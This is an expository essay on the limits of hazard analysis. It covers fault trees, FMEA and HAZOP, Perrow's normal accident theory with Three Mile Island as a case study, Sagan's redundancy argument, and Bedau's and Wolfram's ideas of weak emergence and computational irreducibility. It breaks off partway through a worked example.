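# Interactive complexity and emergent behaviour as limits on foreseeing hazards

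## What hazard analysis tries to foresee

Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before any accident, for ways a system could hurt people or destroy something valuable. Engineers do it for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and medical devices, and regulators in many industries require it. In 1984 the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that this search must fall short for some systems. When a system's parts affect one another in hidden ways and nothing in it can absorb a disturbance, he wrote, small failures will occasionally combine into an accident that nobody could have anticipated. Researchers who study unusually safe organisations dispute this view, known as normal accident theory, as do engineers who design safety into systems and engineers who deliberately cause failures to see what happens.

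### A heated tank

Take a closed steel tank of water with an electric heater inside. A thermostat switches the heater off at 80 degrees. A gauge shows the pressure, and if the pressure climbs too high, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and lets steam out through a pipe. A technician comes by to top up the water.

A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid, such as death, injury or major damage. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. If the tank bursts and injures the technician, the burst is the accident and her injury is the loss. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in some surrounding conditions. Steam blowing across the walkway is a hazard even when nobody is walking there. A failure occurs when a part stops doing what its specification requires, as when the relief valve rusts shut or the thermostat's contacts weld together.

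Some failures create no hazard, and some hazards arise without any part failing. A rusted valve on a cold tank is a failure, but for the moment it endangers nobody. Suppose instead that the designer put the thermostat's sensor next to the cold-water inlet. When a technician tops up the tank slowly, cold water washes over the sensor, and the thermostat keeps the heater on, as it should when the sensor is cold. The rest of the tank boils. The relief valve opens, as it should, and its pipe vents onto the spot where she is standing, putting her in hospital even though every part has met its specification.

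Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, emphasise the difference between reliability and safety. They define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never runs is unreliable but quite safe.

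### How analysts look for trouble

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the parts list. For each part the analyst writes down the ways it can fail and follows the effect outward. A fragment for the tank might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Contacts weld shut | Heater runs on, pressure rises, relief valve opens |
| Thermostat | Contacts stay open | Water goes cold |
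| Relief valve | Rusts shut | None, until something overheats the water |
| Gauge | Reads low | Technician sees nothing wrong |

The rusted valve's entry looks harmless because the method normally considers failures one at a time and assumes that everything else works. It also takes as given the parts list and the analyst's knowledge of how each part can fail. The misplaced sensor appears nowhere because it never fails. For years NASA relied on FMEA and similar qualitative methods. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation had produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative analysis until it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

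A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the event the analyst wants to avoid back through its causes, which she joins with "and" and "or". A tank bursts if the water overheats *and* the relief valve stays shut. The water overheats if the thermostat's contacts weld together *or* somebody bypasses the thermostat. If she estimates how often each cause occurs, she can calculate how often to expect the event. To take invented figures, if the tank overheats once in 100 years and the valve sticks one time in 1,000, multiplying gives one burst in 100,000 years.

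That multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. If scale from hard water jams both the thermostat and the valve, then perhaps the valve is stuck in one overheating out of ten, and the answer becomes one burst in 1,000 years. The risk is a hundred times greater, though the tree looks the same. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Challenger is an example. Leveson and colleagues recount that the managers who approved the launch were reassured by a second O-ring, a backup seal in the rocket booster, but the failure of the primary ring caused the backup to fail too.

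An event tree starts from a trigger, such as a heater sticking on, and goes forward in time. Each fork represents a question, such as whether the valve opens or whether the technician notices, and each path ends in an outcome. The analyst takes the list of triggers as given and assumes that the branches at every fork are clear-cut, although real valves sometimes leak instead of fully opening or staying shut.

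In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team meets to go through the design section by section, combining guide words with physical quantities to produce deviations from what the designer intended. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, includes the guide words "No", "More", "Less" and "Reverse". For the tank, "more temperature" leads to overheating, and "reverse flow" leads the team to ask whether hot water could run back up the supply pipe to a tap. HAZOP is more likely than FMEA to catch problems in which no part fails, but it takes the statement of intent as given. If the intent for the tank reads "keep the water at 80 degrees", nobody is likely to bring up a cold spot beside the inlet. Primatech, a consultancy that writes about the method, complains that teams often just pick quantities off a checklist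 and so probably miss scenarios.

All of these methods also require someone to set the system's boundaries. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguish two kinds. The external boundary determines what counts as part of the system, such as whether it includes only the tank or also the water supply and the contractor who services the valve. The limit of resolution determines how finely the analyst divides the system. They write that "we assume no knowledge" about interactions below that limit. An analyst who treats the relief valve as a single item will therefore never discover that a new water softener makes its rubber seat swell. Following the method's rules does not solve this problem, because the University of Nottingham's *fault tree analysis presentation* warns that no set of rules can guarantee a correct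 tree.

### Complete lists, and what the Lewis committee found

A hazard list can be complete in two senses. It can contain every hazardous state, which looks achievable for the tank: too much pressure, escaping steam or hot water, a surface hot enough to burn, live current in the water, a heater running dry, and perhaps a few more. Or it can contain every route by which the tank can get into those states. This is much harder to achieve, because the routes can depend on the water softener, the contractor's schedule and what the technician was thinking about that morning.

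A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Operators in several industries have to give one to a regulator before they may run a plant. They usually list the hazards, give evidence that the design removes each one or makes it rare enough, and claim that no other hazard, and no other route to a listed one, adds much to the risk. The conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe. Evidence about the listed hazards, however good, doesn't support the claim about what the list leaves out. That claim needs its own support, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

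The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran into this problem in the 1970s. In October 1975 it published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report), a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents, above all core melts, using event trees and fault trees. Critics attacked the study, and in July 1977 the commission appointed seven people under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing such trees. They said that what matters is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. Any figure from the method is therefore always open to revision and to doubt about its completeness.

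They start from the number of possible paths from an initial event to a final outcome, which is perhaps billions in a real reactor. Event trees, fault trees and FMEA each select a subset small enough to study. The useful question is whether that subset leaves out anything significant. The committee called an omission significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

The committee then took up two worries that somebody like Perrow would raise. The first was that an accident could involve several failures spread across different trees, with no common trigger. The committee saw no difficulty in principle, because a tree that bridges other trees is simply another tree, and WASH-1400 had found some of these. The question was still whether the analysts were "wise enough" to think of all the sequences that matter. The second worry was that reactors are too complex for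 the method to give a useful estimate. The members called this a matter of implementation, not principle, but disagreed about it. Nobody since 1975 had found a new sequence that would double or triple the estimated risk, and some members inferred that unidentified sequences might multiply it by a small factor at most. Others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. In a footnote, Frank von Hippel, a physicist on the panel, questioned whether anyone could be so confident about the summed probability of many known and unknown sequences.

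The evidence then available couldn't settle whether the trees had left out any accident sequences. A few years without a new sequence is weak support, particularly if the people looking have the same training as the people who drew the trees. Several hundred reactor-years without a core melt seems stronger, but the lowest melt rate that record could rule out was still higher than the WASH-1400 estimate, by a factor of less than a hundred.

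One calculation shows how an analyst can get into trouble when she cannot trace a dependence between failures. The WASH-1400 team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. If the rods fail independently, the probability is about 10⁻¹². If one rod's failure means on 1% of occasions that all of them fail, it is about 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean:

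√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have given roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷, several hundred times higher, and the data gave no basis for choosing one average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

Still, the group thought the method sound and urged the commission to use it more widely, which is why the fault tree manual exists. Lewis said in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think the study overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it greatly understated the uncertainty.

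### Three uses of "emergent"

People on every side of this debate use the word "emergent", and they often mean different things by it.

When Leveson and colleagues call safety an emergent property, they mean that it belongs to the whole system and not to any single part. An engineer can find out how reliable a relief valve is by testing it, but to judge whether it is safe she has to know where the pipe vents and who stands there, because a valve considered alone is neither safe nor unsafe. An emergent property in this sense can be predictable. For example, the weight a bridge can carry is a property of the whole bridge, and engineers calculate it before the bridge is built.

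The philosopher Mark Bedau uses "weak emergence" for large-scale behaviour that follows from the rules governing the parts but can be derived only by simulating the parts step by step. A short formula gives the time the tank needs to reach 80 degrees, but as far as anyone knows, predicting where each bubble will be a minute after the water boils requires simulating the water moment by moment.

In machine learning, "emergent" has a looser sense. An ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts on examples. Researchers also call an ability or tendency of a trained network emergent when nobody designed it in, as when a network that learned only to predict the next word of a text can also do some arithmetic. The builders might still have been able to predict the ability or find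 it with a quick test.

Much confusion comes from conflating the idea that safety is a property of the whole system with the idea that some processes can be predicted only by working through every step. Both are true, but they don't imply that the safety of a given plant is unpredictable.

### Four ways a hazard can escape

"Nobody could have foreseen it" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

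A system can have too many combinations of failures to check. Thirty parts that each either work or fail give 2³⁰ combinations, a little over a billion. Vesely and colleagues note that a four-engine aircraft with two engines out is six different systems, depending on which two. The limit is the effort required, so faster computers or a simpler design ease it. It matters only if the combinations the analyst skipped include an important one.

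**Too opaque to understand.** Even a single interaction can be hard to recognise as it happens. Suppose the line to a tank's pressure gauge clogs with scale while the tank overheats. The gauge still reads normal, so the technician turns the heater up. Perrow's description of complex interactions includes sequences that are either not visible or not immediately comprehensible, and much of the difficulty he describes falls on operators who have little time in the middle of an event. An analyst with a month to study the system might easily have identified this interaction. Better instruments would help the technician, as would a tank that heats slowly.

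A false belief can hide a hazard from analysis. Suppose a tank's steel passed every test in use when the tank was built, but none of those tests reproduced the way the metal cracks after twenty years of heating and cooling. If the tank cracked this way, the failure would be what the sociologist John Downer calls an epistemic accident, one caused by a well-founded engineering belief that happens to be false. These accidents do not require complexity and can happen even in a plain tank with one weld. Checking more combinations will not help if every check relies on the same false belief. Vesely and colleagues call a decision correct if the information available at the time supported it and good if it turned out well, so approving the steel was a correct decision but a bad one.

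An outcome is **unpredictable in principle** if no method gives it faster than running the process itself, even for someone who knows every rule and has made no mistake. This is by far the strongest of the four claims and the hardest to establish for a real plant. Even where it holds, someone could still foresee the outcome by running a faithful copy of the system in advance. The committee's phrase "conceptually impossible" refers to a different claim, that nobody can prove a tree includes every branch, however long it is. Once someone thinks of a missing branch, an analyst can usually trace it to its outcome by hand.

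## Normal accident theory: why some failures cannot be anticipated

Perrow's argument concerns accident sequences that nobody anticipates. He came to it in 1979, when the commission investigating the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, asked him for a paper on its organisational aspects. He usually explained organisations by who held power in them, but in *Normal Accidents*, an essay for The Montreal Review, he recalls quickly attributing the accident to the plant's complexity and the close connections between its parts.

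Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the way the system is put together makes them possible, not because they are frequent. In the second edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) compares them to dying, which is normal although each of us does it only once.

### The argument step by step

Put as strongly as possible, the argument has six steps.

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. The fault may lie in the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies or the surroundings.
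2. In a large plant, therefore, something is nearly always slightly wrong. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, mentions that ammonia plants, a mature part of the chemical industry, each shut down ten or eleven times a year and had a fire about every eleven months.
3. In some systems, two or more of these small failures can affect one another by a route that nobody planned or nobody can see.
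4. Engineers provide backups and alarms for the failures they expect, mostly one at a time. An unexpected combination can get past them all.
5. The operators then face symptoms that match nothing they have trained for. They settle on the most sensible explanation available, which is wrong, and act on it.
6. If the process is also fast and has no slack, the trouble spreads before anyone discovers the mistake.

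Perrow concludes that a system with both hidden interactions and no slack will eventually have a normal accident, however good its staff and equipment are.

Perrow's argument depends on whether failures can combine in ways that a careful analyst would miss, since few would dispute that parts are imperfect and small failures are common. He argues that they can because the number of possible combinations is, in his view, nearly limitless. He grants that engineers test for multiple failures, but says that reactor operators trained only for accidents with a single main cause, because nobody could train them for all the rest.

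John Downer, the sociologist who coined "epistemic accident", turns this into a point about probability. Engineers ignore a coincidence with odds of a billion to one, but Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, notes that a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible coincidences. Suppose there are a billion, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of happening during the plant's life. The chance that at least one of them happens is

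1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%

and with five billion coincidences it is over 99%. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real plant, and most coincidences would presumably do no harm. It is also true of a footbridge that anything with a steady chance of happening will happen eventually, so inevitability alone does not set reactors apart.

Downer's stronger point is that nobody can pick out the dangerous combination beforehand, because a stuck valve or a tag hanging over a light looks like the many irregularities that never matter. He calls such accidents unpredictable in principle, meaning that their ingredients look significant only in hindsight. He does not mean that only running the process would reveal the outcome.

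Complexity and a lack of slack are standing properties of a system, and *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a web page on aviation safety, correctly objects that a property can't produce an event on its own. The trigger comes from small failures, which happen constantly.

Perrow calls the result a system accident, a term he uses interchangeably with normal accident. According to a review of *Normal Accidents* for an Ohio University course, he defines it as involving "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". A component failure accident also involves one or more failures, but in a sequence that people had anticipated, as when a pump stops and the tank behind it overflows just as the manual warned. Both types begin when a part fails, but they differ in whether designers and properly trained operators had expected what came next. The classification therefore depends on what people knew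 as well as on how the machine behaved.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's 1981 article treats "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near synonyms. The book distinguishes between them, and most of the theory depends on that distinction.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of a system's parts to affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar sequences that people cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow contrasts this with linear interactions, which people either expect or can plainly see. If a crane's cable snaps over a boiler, nobody planned the result, but the crane operator knows what is about to happen, so Perrow counts the interaction as linear.

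Perrow's encyclopaedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists the features that tend to go with each. In plainer words, they are:

| Complex interactions | Linear interactions |
|---|---|
| Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| One part serves several others, so its failure affects them all | Connections serve a single purpose |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Subsystems are separate |
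| Few substitutes are available | Substitutes are easy to find |
| Effects feed back on their causes | There are few feedback loops |
| Controls do several jobs and affect one another | Each control does one job |
| Operators infer what is happening from indirect readings | Operators see it directly |
| People understand some processes only partly | People understand the processes well |

The cargo and engines of the oil tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* were not designed to interact, but they did because they were close together. On its way up the Mississippi, the ship grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the wreck happened to gash the ship where the cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

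Complexity in Perrow's sense does not depend on a system's size or sophistication. He considers fighter aircraft manufacturing linear, for example, though it is far from simple. Even in complex systems, most interactions are linear. The Ohio review gives rough figures of 90% in a system prone to normal accidents and 99% in one that is not.

Tight coupling means that there is no slack or buffer between two things, so that what happens to one directly affects the other. Perrow again lists the signs:

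| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps must come in a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | There is slack to spare |
| Only buffers and backups designed in advance are available | People can find buffers on the spot |
| Only substitutes designed in advance are available | People can improvise substitutes |

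Substitutes appear in both tables, so the two properties are not quite independent even on paper. Still, a system can have one without the other. Perrow put the two on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex across the page and coupling from loose to tight up it. Four of his examples fall in different quarters:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
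| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening, but nobody can isolate the failure or hold back the water. A university is full of unexpected interactions, and even values them, but if a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can take the class or the students can wait a week. A fault in the middle of an assembly line doesn't interact in unexpected ways with a fault near the end, and workers can set defective goods aside. Unlike these three systems, a nuclear plant combines hidden interactions with a process that can't be paused. Perrow puts chemical plants, aircraft and space missions in the same category.

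The chart's axes have no units, and Perrow placed the systems on it by judgement. Later researchers tried to test his placements against accident records. He also thinks a system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once better technology allowed planes to fly in separate, narrow lanes.

### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island used two loops of water. Pumps pushed the water in the first loop through the reactor's core, at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated the water in the second loop, which boiled into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, normally half full of water and half full of steam, was connected to the first loop. The steam cushioned the loop against shocks. No instrument measured the amount of water in the core directly, so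 the operators judged it by the level in the pressuriser.

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. A little water, perhaps a cupful, had probably leaked into the air system that controlled the valves of a water purifier. Emergency pumps started within seconds, but a closed valve on each of their two lines blocked the water. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. Two lights on the control panel showed they were closed. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

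The water in the first loop had nothing to carry its heat away, so it expanded and its pressure rose. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the reactor shut itself down, also as designed, but the radioactive material left in the fuel kept producing about 6% as much heat as before. At thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open.

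The fourth failure was a misleading indicator light, which concealed this one. The plant had installed the light after the same valve failed once before. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The operators looked at the light and believed that the valve was shut.

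Water was escaping from the first loop, and the pressure kept falling. Two minutes into the accident, two large emergency pumps came on automatically and pumped in about 1,000 gallons a minute. If the operators had left them alone, the accident would have been minor. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and instructors had taught the operators not to let that tank fill up, because without its cushion of steam a shock could damage the pipes. About two and a half minutes after the pumps came on, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

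The level gauge accurately showed the water level in the pressuriser, but that level no longer indicated how much water was in the core. After five and a half minutes the pressure was so low that water in the reactor began to boil. Pockets of steam, which engineers call voids, pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators concluded that there was too much water and drained off more.

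The operators had other clues. The pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, but it had been hot for weeks because the valve was leaking. The shift supervisor remembered a reading of about 230°F and put it down to leftover heat, though the plant's records show that it reached 285°F. A hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer that printed the plant's data fell an hour and a half behind.

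Soon after five o'clock the pumps that kept water moving through the core started to shake violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training and switched the pumps off to protect them, the last two at 5:41, which stopped the forced flow of cooling water. The top of the core dried out, and the zirconium alloy tubes that held the fuel became hot enough to react with the steam and give off hydrogen. Some of the hydrogen escaped into the containment building, the thick-walled shell around the reactor, and exploded there that afternoon, but the building held.

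At 6:22 somebody closed a backup valve and ended the leak. Perrow credits the fresh eyes of a new arrival. The testimony is less clear, since Frederick once said that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and another time that he and his colleagues had run out of ideas. By then, more than half of the core had melted or was about to melt.

According to Perrow, any one of the four failures would have been easy to handle alone, and three of them had happened before. The operators received correct but misleading readings and did as they had been trained to do. He adds that the designers had not imagined that steam voids could mislead the operators or that zirconium might react with water, and that somebody had assured an adviser to the state's governor that the reaction would not happen. He presumably means that they had not expected the reaction in these circumstances,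 since the chemistry was already known. The claim about voids is also open to question, because an engineer at another utility had described much the same sequence in a report before the accident.

The four failures contributed unequally. The closed valves on the emergency lines left the steam generators without water for eight minutes, which confused the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. The stuck valve, the misleading light and the rule about the pressuriser together nearly explain the damage. These three still interacted in the way Perrow describes, but the interaction involved fewer failures, and was perhaps more foreseeable, than a list of four suggests.

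Perrow is more persuasive on blame. The commission mainly blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency pumps. He replies that they had to decide before they could know what sort of accident they were in, and that some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, shared their fear of filling the pressuriser at the time. After the accident, the company told operators to leave the pumps running. Some months later that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the company changed it to one closer to the original.

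### When safety devices add danger

The usual response to such an accident is to add another safeguard. Perrow worries that every safeguard is also a part that can fail in its own ways and is connected to the rest of the system. The indicator light at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

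The Fermi reactor near Detroit is perhaps the clearest example of a safety device causing harm. A committee on reactor safety insisted that the builders add some zirconium sheets inside the vessel as a precaution. The sheets did not appear on the blueprints. One came loose in the molten sodium that cooled the reactor and blocked the flow, and part of the core melted. Perrow classes this as a component failure accident, so it does not show that safety devices cause system accidents.

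Engineers rely on redundancy more than any other safeguard, providing several parts that can each do the same job. The fault-tree arithmetic for the heated tank showed how much of the benefit depends on those parts failing independently. Perrow reports an argument by E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, that engineers usually respond to shared failures by adding components, which creates more opportunities for shared failures.

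The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan worked this into a general argument. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards around American nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** an added element can bring a new way for the whole arrangement to fail at once.
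- **Social shirking:** people who know that somebody else is also watching may watch less carefully.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take more risks, for example by running a plant faster.

Invented figures make the first reason clearer. Suppose that each guard has a one-in-ten chance of missing an intruder, and a one-in-500 chance of causing a breach himself, perhaps because he is the person who lets the intruder in. With n guards the chance of a breach is roughly

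(1/10)ⁿ + n/500

which gives 10.2% for one guard, 1.4% for two, 0.7% for three, 0.8% for four and 1% for five. The third guard helps and the fourth does harm. Neither shirking nor overcompensation comes into this sum, and both would make matters worse.

The conclusion is limited, because in the same sum five guards are still far better than one. Bunn, replying to Sagan in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, said that the argument proves only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and leaves open whether adding guards would bring a substantial benefit. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work as described, but not how strong it is at a real plant. Perrow therefore has good grounds for saying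 that a safeguard *can* make a system more dangerous, but whether a particular safeguard will do so has to be judged case by case.

### Who should be in charge

If hardware can't solve the problem, better organisation might. Perrow doubts it, because he thinks the two properties need opposite kinds of organisation.

In a tightly coupled system, events happen fast and in a fixed order, and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so they need to make decisions that everyone else carries out at once. Interactive complexity instead requires giving freedom to depart from the plan to the people closest to the equipment, because they have the best chance of understanding small failures that combine in strange ways.

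A dam can therefore run on central orders, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant needs both, but Perrow thinks it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at once. He found that risky systems erred towards central control, which he attributes to the preferences of designers and managers, though he admits that fast central responses have advantages.

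Central rules for using the emergency pumps could be wrong. "Don't let the pressuriser fill" was the wrong rule at Three Mile Island, and "Leave the pumps on" was wrong elsewhere. Leaving the choice to the operators would have required them to know what was happening in the core, and they didn't. Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign such plants on a large scale and accept lower efficiency.

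### How much Perrow claims

Perrow does not claim that complex technology is always on the verge of disaster or that most disasters are nobody's fault, though people often read normal accident theory that way.

Perrow thought system accidents were rare. American nuclear plants were filing roughly 3,000 reports of unusual events a year. According to the Ohio review, he estimated that about 10% of these described accidents, meaning damage to a whole subsystem or the whole plant, whether or not anyone was hurt. He thought 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents, which makes 15 to 30 a year across the industry, nearly all of them minor. These estimates depend on his judgement of what people had anticipated.

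Perrow did once estimate how often serious accidents happen. In 1981 he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors before Three Mile Island, and predicted about sixteen more in the next five years. That prediction is much more useful than the claim that an accident must happen eventually, because it can be checked and could be proved wrong.

Most accidents, Perrow says, are component failures that people could prevent. They often don't, because managers are under pressure to produce, investigators with something to protect blame the operators, and the public pays much of the cost. The worst disasters of the 1980s fall into this group. A leak of poisonous gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984, and the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters followed in 1986. Perrow says none of these was a system accident,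 because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes that they could have avoided.

For Perrow, a pure system accident is one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. Three Mile Island, his leading example, doesn't quite meet that standard. He writes that the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, and that two weeks before the accident it had left three emergency feedwater pumps out of service in breach of federal rules. He may be right that an accident would have happened eventually even if the company had tried hard, but Three Mile Island can't demonstrate this because the company hadn't.

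Perrow does not claim that every system accident ends in catastrophe. A catastrophe also requires enough poison or explosive, the right wind or a spark, and people nearby who get no warning. A chemical plant at Flixborough in England blew up on a Saturday in 1974, when few workers were there. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in twenty years that could have been as deadly but were not.

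### Abandon, shrink or redesign

Perrow's policy advice depends on whether a system is vulnerable to system accidents and how many people one accident could kill. A university will always have strange mishaps, but that is no reason to close it. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, and a single accident could kill hundreds or poison a large area, he thinks society should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or rebuild it with simpler interactions and more slack.

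Perrow's examples of redesign are practical. Operators could stop storing spent fuel in pools on top of reactors, for which he sees no engineering need. They could move dangerous plants away from cities, or run smaller ones. He says Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than the American type, though far less efficient. In the nineteenth century DuPont built the river-facing walls of its powder works out of flimsy material, so that the frequent explosions would blow out over the water and spare the sheds next door. The company hadn't foreseen the cause of each explosion and didn't have to. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a system-safety paper from MIT, similarly argues against Perrow's pessimism that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

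Abandonment is the hardest of the three to justify from the theory alone. To close a nuclear plant sensibly, a government has to compare the harm from its possible accidents with the harm from whatever replaces it. Perrow's definition of high risk covers accidents but not the damage a technology does when it works as intended, so it excludes the smoke from a coal-fired power station. In 1981 he proposed replacing nuclear power, then about 12% of American electricity, with spare non-nuclear capacity, conservation and solar energy. Whether that would have saved lives depends largely on how much of the spare capacity burned coal.

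## Limits in principle: weak emergence and computational irreducibility

Some philosophers and physicists make a stronger claim than Downer's. They argue that an analyst can predict what some systems will do only by working through every step, even if she knows every part, the exact rule by which the parts affect one another, and the state they start in. If a chemical plant were like that, she could study the drawings indefinitely and still miss some of its accidents.

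### Bedau's definition

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines weak emergence for a system S made of small parts, where a rule D determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A macrostate P is a feature of the whole that consists entirely of facts about the parts, such as the number of bubbles in a tank. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later acts on the system from outside. P is weakly emergent if it can be derived from D and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying D repeatedly and observing the result.

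In strong emergence, the whole has a power over its parts that does not come from the parts. Weak emergence is called "weak" because it involves no such power. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little use for it in science.

His main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Some patterns are easy to predict. Four living cells in a square never change. A glider, which has five living cells, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after four million steps it will be a million cells away if it meets no other living cells.

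The R pentomino also has five living cells, but as far as anyone knows the only way to learn its future is to run it. It scatters debris and shoots off gliders before settling, after 1,103 steps, into a stable arrangement that, leaving aside the escaped gliders, fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells.

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting state grow until they ruin the forecast. Chaos is not the cause here, because the R pentomino's starting state is known exactly and a computer can follow it without rounding errors. Bedau thinks weak emergence is common in all kinds of complex systems, chaotic or not.

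Weakly emergent events can still follow statistical laws. Bedau filled two grids at random. One produced a glider within 26 steps, and the other had produced none after 115. Nobody could have predicted this without running them, but we can run many random grids, measure how often gliders appear, and forecast the rate for the next thousand. Bedau and his colleagues also simulated a population of digital creatures whose genes included their own mutation rate. They expected that scrambling every creature's other genes, so that nothing inherited was worth keeping, would raise mutation rates for a while. When they did this at step 333,333, the rates rose and later fell back.

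Bedau accepts that anyone who can simulate a system can predict its weakly emergent behaviour with complete certainty. A computer simulates the 1,103 steps of the R pentomino in a fraction of a second.

### Two rules and one black cell

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a similar claim in terms of computing effort. He began discussing it in the early 1980s and set it out in a physics journal in 1985. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) defines a process as computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with significantly less work than the process itself takes. Work is measured in computational steps rather than time, so a fast computer can still find the outcome of a slow process before the process finishes.

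His examples are cellular automata, like the Game of Life, but most are simpler. In these, the cells sit in a single row, and each is black or white. A cell's colour in the next row depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule gives the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule's name is its eight outputs read as a binary number.

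Write 1 for black and 0 for white. XOR gives 1 if two cells differ, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is 1. Two of the rules are:

- Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right
- Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Starting from one black cell, with white cells everywhere else, the first rows look like this:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
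| 3 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

Under Rule 90, each new cell is the sum of the two cells diagonally above it, reduced to whether that sum is odd. Adding the two numbers above is also how one builds Pascal's triangle, so a formula gives every cell. At step t and offset x from the centre, the colour is

C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

when t + x is even, and white otherwise. C(t, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from t, and "mod 2" keeps only whether it is odd.

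These numbers soon become enormous, but nobody has to calculate them. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. For the cell 920 places to the left of centre in row 1,000, k = (1000 − 920)/2 = 40. For the cell two places further right, k = 41.

| Number | In binary |
|---|---|
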